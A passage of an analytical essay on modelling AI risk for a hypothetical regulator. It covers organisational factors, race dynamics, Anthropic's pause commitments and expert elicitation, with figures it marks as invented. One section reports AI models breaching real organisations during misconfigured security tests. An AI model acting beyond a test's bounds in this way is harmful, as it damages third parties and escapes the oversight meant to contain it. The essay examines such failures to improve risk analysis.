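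The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On her account, the people involved mostly followed the rules. Each time they saw erosion they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made erosion seem more normal. The night before Challenger's last launch, the engineers who wanted to wait for warmer weather were arguing against years of analyses that their own side had signed.

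This is more awkward for a modeller than a missing component. If she had asked NASA in 1985 how likely the boosters were to fail, years of drift would already have lowered the answer. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) describes something close to this. The few quantitative studies before Challenger had small budgets, and NASA required the analysts to treat its own experts' opinions as data. The experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight, without any formal analysis to support it. The studies then estimated the chance of losing the Shuttle at about one in several thousand.

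Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later calculation showing that applying Bayes' rule to the Shuttle's near misses before Challenger could have produced a much higher estimate of the risk. But many at NASA distrusted such methods. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's head of reliability and safety during the Apollo programme, as saying that statistics "have no place in engineering anywhere". Challenger is therefore weak evidence that formal models mislead organisations, because NASA mostly made little use of them. It is much better evidence that an organisation under pressure will give modellers optimistic figures.

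### The tile study

After the Challenger accident, NASA invited Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, to study part of the Shuttle. Ruvinsky (2003), in *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality*, reports that she avoided the O-rings because she expected NASA to concentrate on the last disaster and wanted to find the next one. She and her student Paul Fischbeck chose the tiles that protect the Shuttle's aluminium skin from the heat of re-entry.

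They divided the surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each, which they list in *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994). In simplified form, the chance of losing the Shuttle through its tiles is

$$P(\text{loss}) \approx \sum_z n_z\,P(D_z)\sum_k P(k \mid D_z)\,P(B_z \mid k)\,P(F_z \mid B_z).$$

Here $n_z$ is the number of tiles in zone $z$, and $D_z$ means that a given tile comes off because of debris or a poor bond. Its neighbours may then come off too, leaving a gap of $k$ tiles. $B_z$ means that heat burns through the skin at the gap, and $F_z$ means that the heat then destroys something the Shuttle needs to fly.

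The estimated risk from the tiles was about 1 in 1,000 per flight, or around a tenth of the total risk to the Shuttle. About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the tile risk. Some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas, because the risk also depended on what lay under the skin.

Up to this point the study was the kind of component model that critics complain about, but Paté-Cornell also went to the Kennedy Space Center to watch the technicians. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes a workforce under heavy pressure to get each Shuttle ready and paid less than other technicians, so that experienced people left. At least one technician was spitting in the glue to make it set faster, which could have weakened the bond later. A few tiles had very poor bonds, even though such tiles could pass the standard pull test. All of this raises $P(D_z)$, so pay and launch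 schedules could affect the probability of losing the Shuttle.

The model also exposed a gap in responsibility. When Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck overlaid maps of debris damage from the first 33 flights, they found a cluster under the right wing and traced it to insulation coming off the external fuel tank. The Marshall centre managed the tank and Kennedy managed the tiles. A study of only the tank or only the tiles could have missed that insulation from the tank was damaging the tiles.

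NASA raised the technicians' pay and used the map of critical tiles to plan inspections. But managers at the Johnson Space Center, who set the maintenance procedures, decided the study didn't justify changing them. NASA never developed a good way to test the bonds without damaging them, and astronauts couldn't repair a gap in orbit. On 2 February 2003, the day after Columbia broke up on re-entry, NASA asked Paté-Cornell for a copy of her report because it had lost its own.

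The Columbia accident only partly supports Paté-Cornell's model. The report had warned about insulation from the tank, and that insulation struck the left wing at launch. But it seems to have hit the reinforced carbon on the wing's front edge first, and Paté-Cornell says that in general she hadn't looked at that material.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is even harder to check. By her account, NASA thought it too high and had a contractor redo the work. The contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead of tiles with weak bonds, and only one tile had been lost in 68 flights. The estimate fell to 1 in 3,000, then returned to about 1 in 1,000 after two more tiles came off. The full flight record can't show which estimate was right, because the chance of 135 flights without a tile disaster was about 87% if the risk was 1 in 1,000 and about 96% if it was 1 in 3,000. So the estimate depended largely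 on which warning sign the analysts chose to count, and NASA had a say in who the analysts were, even though its own safety was in question.

### Turning management into variables

Conventional risk analysis covers the physical system, but doesn't link the performance of its parts to the way an organisation is run. Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, set out to supply that link. SAM stands for system, actions and management, and the analyst adds them in that order. She builds an ordinary model of the equipment, adds the decisions and actions that change its probabilities, and then adds the management policies that make those actions more or less likely. For a failure $F$, actions $a$ and a policy $m$,

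$$P(F \mid m) = \sum_a P(F \mid a)\,P(a \mid m).$$

In an invented example, equipment fails 1% of the time after an inspection and 3% of the time without one. If staff working to a tight schedule skip 20% of inspections, the overall failure rate is 1.4%. If a looser schedule cuts skipped inspections to 5%, the rate falls to 1.1%, and a manager can compare that gain with the cost of the extra time. The formula assumes that management affects the equipment only through the actions on the analyst's list. A policy that works in some other way, such as discouraging people from reporting faults, doesn't change the calculated rate until the analyst adds it.

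The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* applies the method to a ship that loses power, drifts aground and spills oil. The first layer contains those physical events. The second contains the quality of maintenance, which affects the chance of losing power, and the crew's skill. The third contains budgets, deadlines and personnel policy. The crew's skill is a common cause, meaning a single factor that can make several safeguards fail together. An unskilled crew is worse at controlling the drift and at avoiding the rocks if that fails.

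The same document criticises an earlier study of oil shipping in Alaska, which began by assuming that human error caused 80% of the risk. An analyst who goes back far enough can trace almost any technical failure to somebody's decision, so the percentage depends on where she stops. The same problem affects critics' claims that accidents are "really" organisational. Whether or not they are, a regulator needs to know which change, to the equipment or to the organisation, would reduce the risk most.

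However, she may not be able to learn this from the diagram, because its arrows, like those on MTAIR's map, need not represent causation. If rich companies merely tend to have well-kept ships, ordering a poor company to spend more might achieve little.

Paté-Cornell and Murphy drew lessons from three applications of the approach: the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, the Shuttle's tiles, and patients' risks under anaesthesia. The anaesthesia study had unusually good data because doctors in Australia had been filing anonymous reports of problems during operations. After allowing for the many unreported problems, Paté-Cornell's team estimated that a breathing tube came loose in about 7 operations in 10,000. The model then linked accidents to the anaesthetist's condition, such as extreme fatigue, and fatigue to rules on working hours. Such reports are much less useful for estimating how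 far a new rule on hours would help than for estimating how often a tube comes loose.

SAM also represents an organisation at one moment, whereas Vaughan described one that changed gradually. In 2009 the engineers Zahra Mohaghegh and Ali Mosleh, with a colleague, proposed a hybrid model that could represent gradual change. It uses a simulation of feedback over time for the organisation, a Bayesian network for factors that are hard to measure, and fault trees for the equipment. In a model like this, several years without an incident can lead managers to cut training, which makes maintenance worse and raises the probabilities in the fault tree, until an incident frightens the managers into spending again. Mohaghegh and Mosleh applied the hybrid to airline maintenance to demonstrate that the parts could work together, but this does not show that its forecasts are accurate.

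The evidence that organisations act on these models is stronger than the evidence that the numbers are correct. NASA changed its technicians' pay. An airline changed a maintenance procedure after Paté-Cornell's students calculated the chance of an accident that had never happened, in which the flaps and slats drop on one side of the plane at a critical moment. These useful changes came largely from analysts observing how people worked. Someone without a probability model could have noticed the spitting, but would have found it harder to decide which tiles to inspect first.

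### Perrow and Leveson

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more pessimistic account in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in some systems, even with good management. These systems are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in, and their parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee. Extra safety devices might not help, since they give the parts more ways to interact.

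Modellers have found examples of this too. The Shuttle carried spare auxiliary power units in case one failed, but each unit could leak hydrazine, a fuel that can burn or explode. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that a risk analysis had to weigh the added protection against the added danger, and they conclude that more redundancy doesn't always make a system safer. So a modeller can represent the kind of interaction that worried Perrow once she has thought of it. But his deeper point is that the worst accidents come from interactions nobody has thought of, and she can account for those only through the leak term.

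Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that there is no sound basis for assigning a probability to a software error or a bad management decision. Her alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then diagram who controls what and what information the controllers get back. For each instruction or decision, they ask whether harm could follow if somebody failed to give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. They then look for possible causes of each harmful case.

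For the hypothetical regulator, the diagram would run from her office to the developer's managers, from them to the engineers, and from the engineers to the AI system, with test results flowing back. One unsafe decision would be to approve the release while testers still had an unsolved problem. The analyst might then discover that the safety team reports to the manager in charge of the launch, and that the regulator receives only his summary. The analyst could recommend that testers send their results directly to the regulator, without anyone having to estimate how likely the manager was to leave something out.

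Unlike a standard Bayesian network, STPA can handle feedback well, and it applies to organisations as naturally as to machines. In *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, Stringfellow (2010) assumes that pressure to run aerospace systems in a high-risk state is always present, so designers have to plan for it. But STPA lists possible control failures without showing which are likely. If the analyst finds thirty, the regulator still doesn't know whether they justify delaying the system for a year.

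Touzet and colleagues include STPA among the tools for building scenarios, to which a modeller can then attach estimates. Combining the two this way seems sensible, at least for someone who doesn't share Leveson's view of the estimates. The staff could use STPA to find the organisational causes, then estimate probabilities only for the few that might change the decision.

### AI tests that reached real systems

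Recent incidents in AI testing suggest what those causes might be. In July 2026 the developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Other cases involved Meta, Google and Irregular, a contractor that tests the security of AI systems.

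A component model could have included a node for whether the test network was cut off from the internet. Organisational factors come earlier in the causal chain. Someone has to check the network before each test, and when a developer hires a contractor, each may assume that the other has checked, much as different NASA centres were responsible for the tank and the tiles. Someone also has to watch the test and have the authority to stop it. A modeller could have included all of this in advance, with nodes for a confirmed handover, a live monitor and the time allowed for setting up.

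Shared arrangements would have mattered too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a team runs 100 tests and each has a 1% chance of a faulty set-up. If the team sets up each test separately, there is a 63% chance of at least one faulty test, but almost no chance of ten. If every test copies the same template, there is a 99% chance that none is faulty and a 1% chance that all 100 are. The expected number of faulty tests is one in both cases. A modeller who multiplied separate probabilities would miss the 1% chance that every test is faulty, in which case the same mistake can go on for months.

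It is easy to draw the right nodes after an accident. An analyst working in 2025 would probably have thought of the handover, because confusion between organisations is a familiar cause of accidents. It's less clear that she would have given it a high enough probability for anyone to change their plans.

The incidents also affect the regulator's choice because they raise the possibility, which the staff hadn't considered, that testing can itself cause harm. In the staff's model, testing only reduces risk, by finding faults in the safeguards. If it can also cause harm, delaying release by a year for more tests adds a risk that releasing the system now does not, and the staff should count that risk against the delay.

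### Release pressure in the regulator's model

The staff decide to add one organisational cause, heavy pressure to release the system quickly. It can weaken the safeguards, because engineers have less time to fix them. It can also weaken the outside response, because a developer in a hurry may not tell the police or its customers' security staff what to look out for. The staff's invented figures are:

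| | Heavy pressure | Otherwise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this condition | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Outside response fails | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Both fail | 0.09 | 0.0025 | 0.02 |

Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, exactly as in the original chain. But the chance that both fail is now

$$0.2 \times 0.3^2 + 0.8 \times 0.05^2 = 0.02,$$

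which is twice the 1% that the staff got by multiplying 0.1 by 0.1. With a probability of 0.5 that the system is capable of giving serious help to an attacker, the total risk rises from 0.5% to 1.0%, before any leak term. Someone who checked each safeguard's record separately would see no difference between the two models.

The failures are linked because each is evidence that the developer was under heavy pressure. If the safeguards fail, the probability of heavy pressure rises from 20% to 60%, and the probability that the outside response also fails doubles from 10% to 20%.

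Adding the organisation to the model can change the decision. Suppose a year of testing would halve the safeguards' failure rate, whether or not there is pressure. That would lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points in the original chain and by 0.5 in the new model. A regulator who would accept a year's delay only for a reduction of at least 0.4 points would license the system based on the original chain and delay it based on the new model. In this case the critics would be right that leaving out the organisation led to the wrong answer, though the modellers could correct this by including it.

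The result depends heavily on one quantity. If $q$ is the probability of heavy pressure, and $d$ is how much pressure raises each failure rate, then for the same overall failure rate $p$,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + q(1-q)d^2.$$

In the table $d$ is 0.25. If it were 0.1, the chance of both failing would be 1.16%, the total risk would be 0.58%, and the regulator would go back to licensing the system. So a critic who shows that pressure exists, or a modeller who adds a node for it, also needs to know how much worse the safeguards become when people are in a hurry, and the staff have no data on that.

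Adding causes also increases the number of probabilities the model needs. The original chain needed three, and with release pressure it needs six. A node with $k$ two-state causes needs $2^k$ probabilities, so if three more organisational causes affected both safeguards, such as staff turnover or a safety team without authority, each safeguard would need 16 and the whole model 37. The inputs may also depend on each other, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra numbers needed to describe such links can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them.

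A standard shortcut, the noisy-OR, gives each cause its own separate chance of producing the failure. For $k$ causes, it needs about $k$ probabilities instead of $2^k$. But it rules out combinations that are worse than their separate effects would suggest, such as a tight deadline in a company where nobody has the authority to stop a launch. Those combinations are a large part of what worried Vaughan and Perrow, so the shortcut assumes away some of the objection.

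The staff would do better to add few causes and choose them carefully. A cause is worth adding if it acts on several safeguards at once, or if it would be different after a year's delay. Release pressure meets the first condition and perhaps the second, though a delay might only move the deadline. Pressure can also build up over time. Marais (2005) argues for monitoring risk throughout a system's life, involving staff from every level of the organisation, and so would presumably want the regulator to keep checking the pressure after granting the licence. The staff have also drawn no arrows into the pressure node, which implies that the developer's rivals had no influence on its deadline.

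## Adding politics and competition to the model

Rivals and governments react to risk analysts and to the officials they advise, whereas the technicians who spat in the glue were not responding to an analyst's prediction. The regulator's decision therefore changes the probabilities that her staff used to reach it. If she delays the licence, a competitor can bring its own launch forward, a foreign government can pay for one, or another regulator can follow her example.

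People may also react to a forecast in ways that change the outcome. As an invented example, suppose experts privately put the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack next year at 30%, and every ten percentage points in a published forecast prompt governments to take measures that cut the chance by five points. If the experts publish 30%, the chance falls to 15%, so their forecast is too high because governments acted on it. If they publish a figure $f$, the chance becomes $0.3 - 0.5f$, so the only forecast that stays correct after publication is 20%. In a race, a forecast can instead make the predicted outcome more likely. A government that reads that its rival will probably race may start racing itself, and the rival may then do the same.

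### Chance events and choices

Sometimes a model's readers are also the people whose behaviour it predicts. Suppose a government has an even chance of making outside testing compulsory, and the risk of serious harm is 0.4% with the law and 1.6% without it (these figures are also invented). A modeller who treats the law as a chance event reports the average, 1.0%. That figure is reasonable for a company planning around legislation it can't influence, but nearly useless to ministers deciding whether to pass the law, because it doesn't show that the risk is four times as high if they don't. For them, the modeller should make the law a choice in an influence diagram and report both figures. Carlsmith's 5% estimate has the same drawback for any government whose caution he had already factored into it.

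In a related complaint, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI development is not a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. A developer has an obvious reason to like this view, since it makes building AI look compatible with safety. As a point about modelling, it is right for any act the reader controls. But the regulator doesn't control a foreign laboratory, and she still has to consider how likely that laboratory is to release something dangerous.

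Modellers also can't assume that an ordered delay will work like a voluntary one, because a developer that chooses to delay is probably careful in other ways, while one that delays under orders may not be. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-calculus, which Jackson and colleagues mention in their workshop paper, is a mathematical framework for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions. The modeller sets the delay by hand and deletes the arrows leading into it, so that the delay no longer counts as evidence of a careful developer.

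A rival's release is harder to classify. The regulator doesn't choose it, but somebody does, and that person is watching her.

### Why a Bayesian network cannot contain a loop

Suppose two developers, A and B, tend to copy each other. A rushes its release with probability 0.9 if B rushes and 0.1 if B doesn't, and B responds to A in the same way. (The figures are invented.) In a Bayesian network, the probability of any combination of events is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. With arrows in both directions, the rule gives:

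| | B rushes | B doesn't rush |
|---|---|---|
| **A rushes** | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| **A doesn't rush** | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

These add up to 1.64, but the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 1. Dividing each by 1.64 would fix the total, but A would then rush about 99% of the time when B does, instead of 90%. Other loops are worse. If A copies B while B tries to do the opposite of A, as when a defender follows an attacker who is trying to get away, no set of four probabilities fits both descriptions. This problem can't arise without loops, because the modeller can start from the variables that have no causes and work forwards.

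In SaferAI's trial on computer crime, Barrett, Murray and colleagues represent each attack scenario as a network of this kind. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026), which several of the same researchers wrote before the workshop paper, also proposes representing attack scenarios this way. The networks would combine facts about an AI system, such as the quality of the malicious material it can produce, with facts about attackers and the wider world, using evidence from capability tests, attempts to break the safeguards, historical data and expert opinion. The case study, on phishing, covers how realistic and personal the messages are, how far attackers can automate the work, how many messages they send, and what defenders do about it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues expect the first networks to be small or medium-sized and to answer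 narrow questions.

A network like this updates its estimates when new evidence arrives, but it doesn't represent the feedback that occurs when people act on those estimates. For example, a bank might read an estimate and buy a better filter, and criminals might then look for a way around it.

This is a problem because the January paper proposes using the networks to show how close a system is to a risk threshold, and having somebody halt development or restrict release when the system reaches it. Once people act, the probabilities that put the system at the threshold are out of date. A modeller can rerun the network with the restriction in place, which is fine for a single decision. But the rerun won't show what developers do in the year before, when they can see the threshold coming and have an interest in staying just below it or getting it moved. OpenAI's early draft framework proposed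 treating a system as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. A later version dropped the figure, for reasons that Jackson and colleagues could not discover.

### Letting the actors respond

The smallest fix is to give every variable a date. An arrow runs from A's decision in January to B's in February, and from there to A's in March. No arrow goes back in time, so the loop disappears. The yearly nodes for trust in institutions, described earlier, work this way. The modeller has to choose the length of a step. With yearly steps, no one can respond to anyone else within the same year, which is much too slow for this industry. When Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for limits on AI within hours, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*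 (2026). Modellers also usually reuse the same table of responses at every step, although a company can change how it responds.

System dynamics follows quantities that build up and run down over time. In an invented example, two developers each test a new system for 12 months, and each then sets its next testing period at 80% of its rival's last one. After five rounds they both test for about four months, although neither decided to give up testing. The method suits pressures that act slowly, and Mohaghegh and Mosleh used it to represent them in their model of airline maintenance. But the developers in the example keep applying the 80% rule even when the result is obvious, whereas real managers might stop or sign an agreement.

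In an agent-based simulation, a programmer gives each firm and government its own rules and lets them interact. This helps when the differences between actors matter, for example when nine developers are careful and one isn't. However, the programmer has to invent many rules, and very different rules can often reproduce the same history. A good match with the past is therefore weak evidence that the simulation would correctly predict the effects of a new policy.

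Game theorists start from what each actor wants and work out what it would do, given what it expects the others to do. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own. Modellers using the other methods have to supply a rule or a probability for the rival's behaviour. A game theorist can explain that behaviour by what the rival wants, but she has to know what that is. She may also find several equilibria and have no way to choose between them.

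Jackson and colleagues think current methods can't handle the number of variables, and the changing interactions between them, that a full account of AI risk would need. They may be right, but a small model of competition is much less ambitious, and one has existed since 2013.

### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

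A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival succeeds, where $e$ is enmity. When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is small, cutting corners affects who wins more than skill does.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, so they all choose the same $s$. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in place of a rival is worth $se$ to it. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the chance of a disaster if it wins, which happens with probability $1/n$. The gain and the loss balance when

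$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or 1 if that is lower. The chance of disaster is $1 - s$, so it rises with enmity and with the number of teams, and falls as skill becomes more important.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve two cases in which the teams know more. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams know the capability of | 2 teams, $\mu=1$ | 5 teams, $\mu=1$ | 2 teams, $\mu=6$ | 5 teams, $\mu=6$ |
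|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Themselves only | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everybody | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and one that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but the middle row shows an exception. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

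A regulator might use these results to assess a rule requiring developers to publish their test scores. The rule would move the teams from the middle row to the bottom one. With two teams, that lowers the risk from 56% to 42% if $\mu$ is 1, but raises it from 2% to 8% if $\mu$ is 6. Nobody has measured $\mu$ for AI, so she can't tell from the model whether publication would help. But she has learned that it might do harm, which she could easily have missed, and that the answer depends on how much an AI company gains by cutting corners.

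The percentages in the table aren't forecasts. In the model, only one team wins, each team chooses its level of safety once, all the teams are equally hostile to each other, and no government can punish anyone. Real companies can sell similar products at the same time and change their precautions every month. Armstrong and colleagues say that others could refine the model, for example by giving pairs of teams different levels of enmity. The paper still shows that formal models can include competition, which is its whole subject. Critics have a stronger case when they say that nobody knows what values to put into the model.

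### Anthropic's pause rule

One result of the race model has a parallel in a company's policy. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety is $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second-place team. Halving the lead halves the leader's precautions, unless it was far enough ahead to be completely safe.

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It dropped this commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company argued that the overall risk depends on several developers, and that if one pauses while the others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this hadn't yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

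The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which for now means roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that it has contained that risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when rivals are close behind and some of them are careless, which is when many people would most want somebody to stop.

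Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, without removing either commitment. In April it added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and called this a clarification of something already true. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says the company would "strongly consider" doing so.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that in November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. With rivals that close, neither commitment obviously required the delay, so a modeller who relied only on the written rule might have thought it very unlikely.

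The commitments apply only above a threshold, and Anthropic itself judges whether its models have crossed it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate by METR, an independent research organisation, that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with AI responsible for most of the acceleration. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had not found any current model to be over the threshold but that it might reach it soon.

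For a modeller, the lesson is that a safety rule can depend on a competitor. Suppose the hypothetical developer adopts a similar policy. The staff think it would stop itself after a bad test result with probability 0.9 if it had a clear lead and 0.3 if it didn't, and they put the chance of a clear lead at 0.2. (All of these are invented.) The overall probability that it stops is

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.42.$$

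A model from the previous year that used 0.9 for that value would be badly wrong. The regulator could also unintentionally make things worse. A year's delay would shrink the developer's lead, which would make the developer less willing to stop itself the next time.

If every developer adopts the second commitment, the result is a loop in which each is careful whenever it has strong evidence that all the others are. This rule is consistent with either all of them being careful or none of them. The outcome depends on who moves first and whether the others believe them. To represent this, a modeller would need game theory or a time-sliced network, along with some evidence about trust between companies.

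Jackson and colleagues warn in the January paper that developers who compare each new system with existing AI, and never with a world without it, may gradually come to accept intolerable risks. This would be Vaughan's normalisation of deviance across an industry. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. If the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems are dangerous anyway, its board and an oversight trust must approve the risk report, which must include an analysis of competitors. This makes the argument easier to challenge, though every developer could still make it.

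### Probabilities for climate policy

Climate scientists have already argued about whether to put probabilities on political choices. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 but declined to say how likely any of them was.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year. Officials have to know how likely dangerous warming is before they can decide how much to spend on avoiding it. He argued that if the experts wouldn't give probabilities, people who knew less would supply their own, perhaps by treating every scenario as equally likely.

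Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They said that probabilities in the natural sciences are based on repeated measurements, but the twenty-first century happens only once, so nobody can measure how often governments would cut emissions. They feared that expert guesses about social choices would look like scientific findings and hide how uncertain the future was.

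The IPCC has mostly followed Grübler and Nakicenovic. Its 2021 report gives a range of warming for each of its main scenarios, such as 2.1 to 3.5°C by the end of the century for the middle one, and states how likely that range is if emissions follow that path, but it doesn't assign a probability to the path itself. Schneider's worry turned out to be reasonable, though. Many researchers treated a scenario with very high emissions as the expected future, and by 2021 others were openly disputing whether it was plausible.

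Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify who the reader is. Governments negotiating over emissions are choosing the path, so they need to see what follows from each one. A town deciding how high to build a sea wall has almost no influence on global emissions and can't build a different wall for every scenario, so it needs probabilities, even poor ones. The regulator is more like the town when she considers a foreign rival, because she has little influence over what it does, and more like the governments when she considers a licence, because that decision is hers.

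### A rival in the regulator's model

With release pressure in the model, releasing the system now carries a 1.0% risk of serious harm. The staff had assumed that a year of testing would halve the safeguards' failure rate. If the delay also cut the chance of heavy pressure from 20% to about 6%, the developer's own risk would fall to 0.2%. But the staff now add a rival, which might respond to the delay by releasing a less careful system that carries a 2% risk. All of these figures are invented. They set out the results as the IPCC might:

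| | Risk of serious harm |
|---|---|
| Release now | 1.0% |
| Delay, and the rival does not respond | 0.2% |
| Delay, and the rival releases | about 2.2% |

If $q$ is the probability that the delay prompts the rival's release, delay lowers the total risk only when

$$0.2\% + q \times 2\% < 1.0\%,$$

which means that $q$ must be below 0.4. (The formula ignores the tiny chance that both systems cause harm.) At 0.3 the delay reduces the risk to 0.8%, and at 0.5 it raises it to 1.2%. More testing makes this developer's system safer in both cases. A model without the rival would recommend the delay every time, so here the critics' complaint about missing politics would be decisive.

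The value of $q$ should be the amount by which the delay raises the rival's chance of releasing its system. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of releasing it this year if the regulator grants the licence and a 60% chance if she doesn't. Then $q$ is 0.3, and the delay is worthwhile. The existing 30% chance adds the same amount to both options, so it cancels out. The staff can easily get the wrong $q$ by asking an expert "how likely is the rival to release during the delay?" The expert will answer 60%, and the staff will reject the delay.

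The 0.4 threshold also depends on how dangerous the rival's system is. If that system carried a 1% risk, delay would be safer for any $q$ below 0.8. At 4%, delay would be safer only for $q$ below 0.2. The two estimates may be connected, since a rival that launches earlier has less time for testing.

Close observers of the industry disagree about the real-world counterpart of $q$. Amodei argues that a pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States should pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Under this plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would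 resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

Lifland's plan involves both trying to influence China's response and finding out what it is. A single value of $q$, fixed in advance, can't represent that. The staff could represent it better by adding a later decision to the diagram, where the regulator sees what the rival has done and either continues or ends the delay. They could also add an option to approach the rival's own regulator first. If a joint delay made the rival less likely to release than it is now, $q$ would be negative, and waiting would be safer than the 0.2% in their table suggests.

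Each of these versions still requires the staff to estimate what the rival would do. The people who know most about the rival's plans work for it. Many of the other people with relevant knowledge work for the developer that wants the licence, which would benefit if the regulator believed that $q$ was high.

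## Getting probabilities from experts and keeping their reasons

To estimate $q$, the amount by which a delay would raise the rival's chance of releasing its system, the regulator's staff could ask people with nothing to gain from the answer, such as academics and officials in other countries. These people know less than the insiders do and will probably disagree. If the staff only asked each of them for a number and averaged the results, they wouldn't know whether everyone had answered the same question or why each person had chosen their number.

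Modellers use expert elicitation to deal with both problems. Most versions descend from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts make estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's estimates and reasons, and then revise their own. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) estimates that a typical three-round study takes three to four months, and notes that a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several years.

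### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI used a variant called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. For their model of ransomware attacks on small companies, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The team described an imaginary AI system by the hardest benchmark task it could solve. Their methods paper defines this to mean that the system solves that task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, and usually fails at anything harder. Each expert estimated one factor in the model, such as the chance that criminals with this system would get into a company's network. With ten factors and five levels of ability, there were 50 estimates in each round.

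In the first round the experts worked alone and gave four numbers for every estimate: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. Letting people state their own confidence helps because people asked for a 90% range usually make it too narrow. The experts also wrote down their reasons. They then met online, where superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, questioned them about those reasons. An IDEA discussion is meant to let people share evidence and find out where they have understood the question differently, not to make them agree. Afterwards the experts revised their estimates privately, and a computer combined the results.

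The way the computer combines them can affect a decision. Experts tend to give the value they think most likely, but a regulator who goes by average outcomes needs the mean. For quantities such as the damage from an attack, SaferAI used a curve with the mean

$$\frac{a + 4m + b}{6},$$

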